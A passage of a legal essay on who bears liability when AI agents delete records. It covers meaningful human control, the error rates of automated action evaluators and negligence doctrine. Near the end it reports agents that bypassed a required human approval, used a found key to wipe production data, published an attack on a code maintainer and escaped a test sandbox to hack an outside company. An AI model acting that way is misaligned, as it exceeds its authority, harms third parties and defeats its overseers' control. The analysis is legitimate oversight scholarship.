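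Suppose all five points favour the firm. The employee was experienced, got a clear warning, had plenty of time, could refuse freely and had answered no other prompts. The firm can then show that it set up a sensible check, but the employee will have to explain why they approved the deletion. If they did not bother to read the warning, they were careless and the firm is liable for that carelessness. If they read it and had a good reason to believe that the records were a spare copy, perhaps nobody at the firm was careless, and the client may have to pursue the product maker or bear the loss.

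If all five points go against the firm, the click is very weak evidence that anyone took care. It may even help the client by showing that the firm relied on a check it should have known would fail. The log would list the deletion as human-confirmed in both cases.

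## Meaningful human control as a condition of responsibility

Soldiers can face the same problem as the employee, with lives at stake. A soldier may have only a few seconds to accept a target that a computer has picked out, and a careless click can kill people. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have argued for two decades about how much a person must know and control before others can fairly hold them responsible for what a machine did. Most of them were thinking about blame and punishment, so only some of their answers help with the client's claim for €100,000 over the deleted records.

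### The responsibility gap

When a machine does damage, people traditionally hold its manufacturer or operator responsible. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this no longer works for machines that learn. The argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it.
2. A learning machine changes with experience, so its manufacturer and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
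3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible.

Society could either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap," in which nobody is responsible for some harms under the traditional concepts.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and they could not foresee everything a learning system would do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

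Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander who decides whether to send a weapon controls whether it does harm, even if the weapon picks the targets. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible can mean condemning their choice, demanding an explanation, or insisting that they put things right. The last two may still make sense when nobody deserves condemnation.

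Himmelreich's reply works well against the second step of Matthias's argument, at least for the storage firm. The firm can predict that an AI agent with access to client records will sometimes delete the wrong folder, even if it cannot predict which one or when, and it could have refused that access. The reply is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, so there may still be a gap in blame, though a much smaller one than Matthias described.

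### Control or judgment

If the commander's decision to send the weapon always counted as control, every weapon that someone had switched on would be under human control. Campaigners wanted a stricter test, and in 2013 Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the phrase in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. They wrote that most people would reject a weapon that used force with no human control, and that a person isn't really in control either if they press a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation. In the terms used for AI agents, that attack would be human-confirmed.

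The United States prefers a different formula. A Defense Department directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment hours before an attack, when deciding where and when to use a weapon, without controlling the weapon during the attack. Because the level of judgment need only be "appropriate", it can vary with the weapon and the situation. American officials have argued that automation sometimes carries out a commander's intention better than manual control would.

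Both formulas are vague. "Appropriate" could excuse almost anything, and "meaningful" doesn't tell an engineer what to build. Human Rights Watch said in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that it cared more about the substance of the requirement than about the term.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

Governments have negotiated over the phrase "meaningful human control" under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

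From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a draft that joined the two ideas. The December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An earlier draft also dealt with token involvement by classing a weapon as autonomous even if it needed "nominal human input after activation". The campaigners at Article 36 welcomed this in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a way to close a loophole.

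The hardest issue was at what point the human has to act. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked governments whether a person must always directly control a weapon while it selects and attacks a target, or whether indirect control beforehand is sometimes enough. A firm makes the same choice when it decides whether its AI agent should ask before every deletion or work under a general permission.

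The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It requires control and human judgement, as In den Bosch explained a few days later at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments responded differently. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Türkiye, in another United Nations transcript, denied that the phrase created any new legal standard or required constant direct control. Greece preferred the earlier word order, "human judgement and control", but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

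The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also identified serious omissions, above all the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Stanciuc (2026), citing other outlets, reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The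 ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

A court would therefore not find an agreed definition of human control here. There is more agreement that a machine cannot be held responsible. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the draft's statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and added that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Without that condition, a rule could name a commander as responsible for every attack without giving the commander any real power to prevent one.

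### Tracking and tracing

The most developed attempt to define meaningful human control is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the observation that a person can be "in the loop" without enough information or options to influence what happens. They use John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone on a powerful drug may fail the first condition, and a brainwashed person may fail the second by responding to someone else's reasons.

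Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a single mind to a system of people, software and screens. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The **tracking** condition requires a system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Whether it does depends on how it would have behaved if the circumstances had been different. A well-known image classifier was very good at distinguishing wolves from huskies, but researchers discovered that it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Even when its answers were right, it was tracking the wrong thing. Tracking can be imperfect if it is reliable enough for the purpose. The relevant reasons also needn't be the user's, since a self-driving car should follow the legislature's traffic rules even if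 its passenger is in a hurry.

**Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet two requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use might have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand a system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but nobody satisfies the tracing condition, which produces a responsibility gap.

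Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for the crash because they decided to drink and drive. So neither condition requires a person to decide on each attack, though some scholars insist on this. On this account, the people in charge can exercise control earlier and from further away, if they understand the system and use it only where it behaves as they intend.

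An act can be under meaningful human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon, which is why others can blame the commander.

### The three approval statuses

Suppose the employee confirmed the deletion of the bookings. The firm's reason for caution is that clients may still need their records. The AI agent selected the folder because nobody had opened it for a year, and the prompt showed only its name and the number of files. The prompt would have looked the same if the client had closed down and no longer needed the records, so unless the employee happened to know the client, they would have confirmed the deletion either way. Like the classifier that looked for snow, the AI agent and the employee together responded to something other than the relevant fact, which here is whether the client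 still needed the records, so tracking fails.

Tracing may also fail. The employee may accept responsibility for approvals but wrongly believe that the product checks for a second copy before it proposes a deletion. The product maker may know that it doesn't, but consider approvals the customer's responsibility. As with the programmers and commanders, nobody then has meaningful control over the deletion, even though a human confirmed it.

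An autonomous deletion can meet both conditions. Suppose the firm's storage manager lets the AI agent reach only a folder of temporary files and has deleted files kept for thirty days. The manager has tested the agent on realistic examples, knows that it will not ask before deleting, and accepts responsibility for any mistakes. Every night the agent deletes files that nobody looks at. Restricting where a machine operates can control it better than asking someone to watch it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists.

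The autonomous deletion in the original example is different because the employee switched off the checks while the AI agent could reach client records. After that, nothing in the system responded to the client's needs. But if the employee knew that the agent might delete live records, their responsibility traces back to when they changed the setting, much as the drunk driver's traces back to the first drink. The record of that change therefore matters more for deciding responsibility than whether the deletion is called "autonomous".

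An automated evaluator can improve tracking if it receives the right facts. An evaluator with an up-to-date list of active clients could block the deletion of the bookings, and would allow it if the client had left. But an evaluator can never satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a person at the firm or the product maker who knows what the evaluator misses and accepts responsibility for relying on it. If the evaluator checks only for malicious commands while the firm believes the evaluator protects client records, the deletion is evaluator-approved but fails both conditions.

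A court would have trouble using these conditions as a legal test because someone has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that this depends on the norms people bring to it. The firm's reasons might favour cheap storage, while the client's might favour keeping everything. Tracing requires only that someone be "in a position to understand". If it required actual understanding, a firm could avoid responsibility by keeping its staff ignorant.

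### What the human is there to do

Tracking and tracing describe a whole system, but rules about AI often just require a human in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price use that phrase for a person involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. They identify nine possible roles for this person: to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, bear liability, slow the process down, stand in as a sign that human values count, preserve a job, and help users deal with the system. They criticise lawmakers who require a human without specifying the role, since each role needs different skills and working conditions.

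The employee's click could serve several of these purposes. The employee can correct errors only with time, information about the client and the power to refuse. Requiring a click slows the AI agent down even if the employee isn't paying attention. If the purpose is only to have someone bear liability, the employee's name in the log is enough. Problems arise when a product maker designs a prompt for one purpose and a court treats it as evidence of another. If a court took a name in the log as proof that someone had looked for errors, the employee would become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

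Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what those policies expect. The requirement can still make a bad system look acceptable. An agency that might have rejected an unreliable algorithm may adopt it because an official will check the results. If the official then misses an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

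Green was writing about governments, and a small firm could not realistically hold a public review of its storage software. But the demand for evidence that oversight works applies easily to firms too, especially since professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed them. It also applies to oversight duties such as the one in the EU's AI Act. A firm that had to show its check catches errors would gain little by adding prompts that only shift the blame.

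### From blame to compensation

Moral responsibility and liability should be kept apart, although Matthias wrote that the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine could not be held "morally responsible or liable" for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability and some other kinds of civil liability require only fairly simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An employer can already be vicariously liable without being to blame, and a legislature could likewise make the firm pay the client €100,000 regardless of who approved the deletion.

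A gap in blame is harder to close for autonomous weapons than in civil law. Victims of war crimes want more than money, but convicting a commander who had no real control would be unjust, and compensation from the state would not replace a fair conviction. In civil law, the gap leaves the client unpaid only where liability depends on fault, and a legislature can change that.

The strongest moral objection to autonomous weapons also has little relevance to office software. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a "moral red line", however good the technology becomes. Few people would say that about an algorithm deleting folders. If an AI agent deleted folders more reliably than a clerk, requiring a human click would slow the work without protecting anyone.

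The refusal to count nominal input as control does carry over, and so does the search for a person who both understood the system and had to answer for it. Under fault-based liability, a court can use that search to identify who was careless. Under strict liability, the search can still help divide the loss after the client has been paid. If the product maker knew that employees believed the program checked for second copies, and left the prompt as it was, the maker should bear a large share of the €100,000. The employee, who had no say in the design and gained nothing from the savings, should rarely bear any of it.

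## Approval by an automated evaluator

In the second version of the deleted-records example, the log would show an approval from an automated evaluator. It isn't obvious whose approval that is, because several parties helped decide what the evaluator would let through.

### How an evaluator decides

An evaluator reads the user's instructions and the AI agent's proposed action, compares them with a written policy, and allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

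Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an evaluator that starts with a quick yes-or-no check, which leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the evaluator looks again and reasons before deciding. It reads the user's messages and the AI agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see what the tools returned, because a file or web page could contain hostile instructions. The evaluator therefore has less information about what it is protecting. For example, it can't tell how the agent chose a folder that the user never named.

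Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out the policy's several levels. A few rules block an action whatever the user wants. Most allow it if a written exception applies or the user asked for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. After a block, the AI agent normally looks for a safer route. A person gets involved after repeated blocks, or if a written rule requires a prompt to the user.

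Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms, although sessions run from a script still start in Manual mode.

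OpenAI added a comparable mode, Auto-review, to its coding tool Codex in April 2026. It reviews only actions that would leave the *sandbox*, a restricted area where the AI agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the evaluator approved 713 of the other 720. Claude Code's evaluator likewise skips most file reading and most edits inside the project folder. These unreviewed actions are autonomous, so a log that recorded only "auto mode on" would overstate how much the evaluator had approved.

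### How often evaluators are wrong

A *false negative* is a dangerous action that the evaluator allows, and a *false positive* is a harmless one that it blocks. In March 2026 Anthropic tested its evaluator on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's AI agents and on 52 real "overeager" ones, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The false positive rate was 0.4% on the ordinary actions, and the false negative rate was 17% on the overeager ones. With only 52 overeager actions, each one changes the false negative rate by about two percentage points.

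Later tests used other products, models and kinds of danger, so the figures below don't form a trend.

| Published | What the evaluator judged | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Code: real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| April 2026 | Codex: invented overeager actions, and real ones that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| August 2026 | Claude Code: attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research | 7% | Not given |
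| November 2026 | Claude Code: vaguely worded tasks | 54% | 37% |
| November 2026 | Codex: vaguely worded tasks | 93% | 10% |
| November 2026 | Qwen Code: vaguely worded tasks | 80% | 31% |

The 7% miss rate was measured after Anthropic had strengthened the evaluator against Apollo's attacks. Before that, it was 12%. In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, also from August, the evaluator missed 11% of the planted commands. The November figures come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks came from a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of the user's permission unclear, which makes the figures less alarming than they look.

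### How far the user's consent reaches

Anthropic found that in most of the misses from its March test, the evaluator had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, the user might have asked for a tidy-up without mentioning a force-push, or approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the evaluator's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

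In agency law, this would be a question about the scope of actual authority, and the evaluator has to resolve it with less context than a human assistant would have.

Yang and colleagues show how much an evaluator's decision can depend on the wording of the user's request. In one of their tasks, the user asks the AI agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this restriction. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the evaluator approves. When the request includes the restriction, the evaluator blocks the same action.

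Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. A human reviewer with the same information could not have known those rules, though a sensible one might have asked about them. After Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the three evaluators missed 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 67% to 92% of the same actions without it. They also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the AI agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

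The easiest precaution is often a clearer instruction, which the user or the deployer can write. But the vendor knows better than either of them that vague requests cause misses, and it could have the product ask about the limits. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode instead encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That makes long tasks run more smoothly, but it also removes a chance for the user to mention that the bookings were off limits.

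Missing information doesn't explain every out-of-scope action that an evaluator approved. In one run with the limits stated, the Codex evaluator rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, then approved 16 of them. In explaining most of these approvals, it mentioned that the action was small or reversible. In law, an act doesn't become authorised because it would do little damage.

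### Whose approval it is

The vendor writes the evaluator's fixed instructions and default rules, and normally picks the model. In Claude Code, the deployer can add rules for all its staff through central settings. Users can add their own entries but can't delete the deployer's, although a user's exception can override some of the deployer's softer rules. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement in Codex, where the company's policy takes precedence over the user's.

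The user also writes the words that the evaluator may treat as consent. A user who wrote "delete the bookings folder" has approved the deletion in any ordinary sense, but one who wrote "tidy up" has not, even if they chose auto mode. Many users haven't chosen it, since it is now the default.

It would be fairest to attribute a pass to whoever was responsible for what let the action through, whether that was an error by the evaluator, an exception someone had written or a clear instruction. That requires a record good enough to tell these apart. In the design Anthropic described, the evaluator writes no reasoning for an action that clears the quick first check, so the record of most approvals contains only a "no" to the question of whether to block. The Codex evaluator gives a reason for its decision, and Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews by default. Those reasons might not reflect what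 produced the decision, but a court could start from them.

### Certifiers and inspectors

Courts have dealt before with those who approve something that later does harm. In the European Union, a manufacturer of breast implants must hire a *notified body*, an organisation officially recognised to check products before they go on sale. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland did this for the French manufacturer PIP, which secretly filled some of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP became insolvent, so a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000.

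The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read invoices. But it must act "with all due diligence", and if evidence suggests that a product breaks the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the certifier's work is meant to protect patients, but national law decides whether they can claim compensation from the certifier.

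French courts have disagreed about when a certifier is liable for failing to detect a defect. In 2021 an appeal court ordered TÜV to pay more than 13,000 women because it should have noticed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). In May 2023 France's highest court overturned all or part of the judgments of three appeal courts and sent the dispute to Lyon (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023). The following year, it held that the certifier could be liable if it should have made inspections that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

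An evaluator resembles a certifier in that it can't examine everything and people outside the contract depend on it. The certifier's duty to react to warning signs applies well here. If a vendor's evaluator keeps passing deletions that the evaluator itself rated as poorly authorised, the vendor has the kind of evidence that a certifier must not ignore. The certifier's discretion is harder to extend to the vendor, because the EU court tied it to strict requirements of independence and expertise, and a product maker that checks its own AI agent lacks that independence. A company can also hardly plead that its own product deceived it, whereas the certifier TÜV could plead that the manufacturer PIP had deceived it. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* recounts that PIP falsified its invoices.

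American law has a more general rule about careless inspectors. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary from 1965, covers anyone who undertakes a service for another that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. If they do it carelessly and physical harm results, they are liable to the third person in any of these situations:

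- their carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- they had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because someone relied on the service.

Injured workers have used the rule against insurers that inspected their employers' premises and missed a danger. The client could argue that the product maker undertook to check deletions for the firm, and that the firm stopped checking them because it relied on the evaluator. Whether the evaluator increased the risk depends on what checking it replaced. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

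This claim faces two serious obstacles. Section 324A covers physical harm, and a court may decide that lost records aren't physical harm if the storage equipment still works. The client would also have to prove that the product maker's staff carelessly designed, tested or maintained the evaluator. One missed deletion wouldn't prove carelessness, because careful inspectors also miss things.

### A part of the product

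The evaluator in the example came with the product, so it seems more like the guard on a circular saw than like an inspector. When a guard fails, the manufacturer's liability depends on whether the saw, including the guard, was as safe as it should have been. On this view, the evaluator's approval does not count in the manufacturer's favor, because the client is complaining that the evaluator wrongly approved the act.

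This is the best of the three analogies when one company supplies both parts. It also directs attention to choices the manufacturer actually made, such as the one behind Anthropic's March figures. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second check cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. That may well be a reasonable trade, because people who are constantly interrupted switch the checks off. A claimant's lawyer would ask why the manufacturer made the same trade for permanent deletions as for everything else, when the product could have referred deletions to a person.

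A guard that sometimes fails isn't necessarily defective, so the client could still lose the case. European product liability law also may not cover a business's lost data.

### What a pass proves

The firm might offer the pass as evidence that it took care. The strength of that evidence depends on how much less often the evaluator passes bad actions than good ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager and Anthropic's March rates apply. Out of 100,000 actions, the evaluator would pass 17 of the 100 overeager ones and about 99,500 of the other 99,900. An action that passes would then have roughly a 1 in 5,900 chance of being overeager, down from 1 in 1,000, so the pass has some value as evidence.

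On vaguely worded tasks, such as "Tidy up the storage", the evaluator's approval gave almost no indication of whether an action was permitted. Codex approved 93% of the out-of-scope actions and 90% of the permitted ones. None of the three products showed a statistically significant difference in approval rates between the two groups.

A court should therefore give the firm some credit for keeping a tested evaluator switched on, but very little for the evaluator's approval of the deletion. Nobody at the firm took any care at the moment of the deletion, and most evaluator-approved actions that end in a lawsuit are ones the evaluator should have stopped. The firm would deserve even less credit for using the evaluator if it had ignored advice like Anthropic's to have people review sensitive operations, or a warning like OpenAI's that its mode does not guarantee security.

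### When one company makes both

If the same company trains the AI agent and the evaluator, both may make the same mistakes. Vendors try to limit this by separating the roles. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle, while the evaluator only has to decide whether the action should run. But this separation doesn't remove blind spots that both may have from training.

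The evidence for shared blind spots is thin. In the November tests, each product used models from a single company, and Qwen Code used the same model as agent and evaluator. But when Yang and colleagues gave the same 227 actions to nine models, including ones from rival companies, all of them made many mistakes. Miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%, and the setup that best separated permitted from unpermitted actions still missed 29% of the unpermitted ones and blocked 30% of the permitted ones. That suggests the mistakes came mainly from the missing information, which an outside evaluator would have needed too. The test didn't measure whether models from one company tend to miss the same actions, so it can't rule out shared blind spots.

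The evaluator's independence matters more for incentives and evidence. A product maker loses customers if its evaluator interrupts them too often. An outside company would be freer to block actions, and its log would be harder for the product maker to alter. If the product maker went bankrupt, an injured person could also sue the outside company, which might be insured. But using a separate company doesn't guarantee a better check, because the product maker may choose and hire it, as the breast implant maker PIP did with TÜV Rheinland.

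### The deletion that the evaluator passed

Suppose the firm's storage product had rules like Claude Code's, which by default block mass deletion on cloud storage and the deletion of existing resources that the user didn't name. The employee asked only for a tidy-up, so the evaluator should have blocked the command. It could have passed for several reasons, and who should be held responsible depends on the reason.

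| What let the deletion through | Who should bear most of the loss in the end |
|---|---|
| The evaluator misapplied a default rule | The product maker |
| The firm had added an exception for folders nobody had opened for a year | The firm |
| The employee had told the AI agent to delete the bookings folder by name | The firm, if the employee was careless |

In the first case the firm is partly to blame, because it gave an AI agent access to client records and relied on a check that its maker had described as fallible. The client could fairly collect the €100,000 from the firm, which could then try to recover most of it from the product maker. In the second case the evaluator followed the firm's instructions, so the firm would have a weak case against the product maker unless the product had made the exception look safe.

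If the firm had bought the evaluator from an outside company, that company could share the loss in the first case. It would probably reply that the storage product never sent it the list of active clients. If the contract required the product maker to send that list, much of the loss should return to the product maker.

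## Autonomous acts, negligence and autonomy as a defence

In the third version of the deleted-records example, the employee had switched the checks off, so neither a person nor an evaluator considered the delete command. To prove carelessness, the client's lawyers have to look at who made the earlier decisions to let the AI agent act unchecked and to give it access to the bookings.

### Carelessness before the act

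Since an AI agent cannot be negligent, a court examines the choices people made before the unchecked act: which job to give the agent, which files it could reach, which actions needed a check, and whether anyone could undo a mistake. Members of IMDA's working group generally thought a party would be careless if it put too few safeguards in place within its own area of control. A deployer could also be careless by choosing an unsuitable job for the agent. The members found it much harder to say how many safeguards are enough.

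In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test: a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If one in 1,000 of the AI agent's folder deletions destroys records worth €100,000, the expected loss is €100 per deletion. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If employees catch bad deletions at the same rate, a check that takes €2 of an employee's time still prevents €13.60 of expected loss. Keeping the AI agent out of client folders might cost almost nothing and prevent nearly the whole €100. Courts rarely have such neat figures, but the comparison shows why permissions and backups may matter more than approval prompts.

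The same test can favour autonomy. If the AI agent deletes only temporary files and a wrong deletion costs €5, the expected loss at the same error rate is half a cent per deletion. A firm would not be careless if it chose not to pay someone €2 to check each one. Members of the working group suggested automating routine tasks and requiring human authorisation for significant decisions.

A rule requiring approval may not be enough if the AI agent can get round it. The working group discussed a real case in which an AI agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to add the fix to the company's live software, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and made the change anyway. The change's approval status would be "autonomous", although the company had required human approval. A court would want to know whether that requirement was only an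 instruction or a technical barrier, such as a system that refuses any change without the engineer's key.

### What the defendant had to foresee

A firm might reply that it could not have predicted what its AI agent would do. Negligence law limits liability to foreseeable harm, but IMDA distinguishes three things a defendant might fail to foresee.

| What was unforeseeable | In the example | Usual effect on a negligence claim |
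|---|---|---|
| The risk of harm | Nobody could expect the AI agent to harm the client at all | No duty of care, so the claim fails |
| The type of harm | The firm could expect some harm, but not lost data | The client cannot recover for lost data |
| The manner of harm | The firm could expect lost data, but not that the AI agent would mistake live bookings for abandoned files | None |

The classic authority for the last row is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords decision in a Scottish case. Workers had left a manhole open under a tent in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not. The duty was to protect children from burns, and a defendant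 who neglects that duty should not escape liability because the burns happened in an unexpected way.

This rule removes much of the difficulty with AI agents, because they often cause foreseeable types of harm in unexpected ways. The working group imagined a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent would cause financial losses, if only through bad trades. The rule's weakness is that the result depends on how broadly the harm is described. The theft was foreseeable if the type of harm is "financial loss", but perhaps not if it is "theft from strangers". The law has no exact rule for choosing the description, and members conceded that the line between type and manner can be fine.

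Some members went further and argued that, since everyone knows AI agents behave unpredictably, anyone who develops or uses one might be taken to have foreseen and accepted the risk. This argument is too broad, because if it were enough to foresee that something unforeseen might happen, foreseeability would exclude almost no harm from liability. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can help to establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not help a court divide fault between a user and a developer who could both have foreseen trouble.

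### Three incidents from 2026

The production database deletion that IMDA mentions happened at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude, had deleted the company's live data and backups in nine seconds. By Crane's account, the AI agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the key for managing web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions, and Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

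PocketOS and its customers bore the immediate loss, as rental businesses had to reconstruct bookings until Railway recovered the data. The way the data was lost was surprising, but data loss is the type of harm that backups and restricted keys are meant to prevent. PocketOS could have stored the key more safely, and Railway could have limited what the key allowed or delayed the deletion. A court could find either company careless without deciding why the AI agent deleted the data.

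The coding agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026 had much broader permission. According to Yao, its operator had reportedly let it look for bugs, propose code changes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog. After the maintainer rejected its code, it wrote and published a personal attack on him. The operator had authorised the blog but did not review this post, which harmed the maintainer's reputation. Anyone who lets software publish unreviewed posts about its dealings with real people can expect that it may publish something damaging about one of them, even if they might not expect it to retaliate over rejected code.

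The most serious incidents involved AI companies' own agents. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that Anthropic's models breached outside organisations during testing. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models also got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had authorised tests of hacking ability, but not attacks on outsiders. No person approved the intrusion, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face got in touch. Other AI companies may supervise their tests in a similar way. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

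California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but its main allegation would suit a negligence claim. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

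OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Common practice is relevant to what counts as reasonable care, but it isn't decisive. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners were liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned their crews of a storm, although few tugs carried them at the time. Similarly, AI labs that test dangerous models with too little supervision may be careless even if every lab does the same.

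The organisations whose systems the agents entered bore the immediate losses. California is asking for penalties and an injunction, so even if the state wins, Hugging Face may have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

### "The AI did it"

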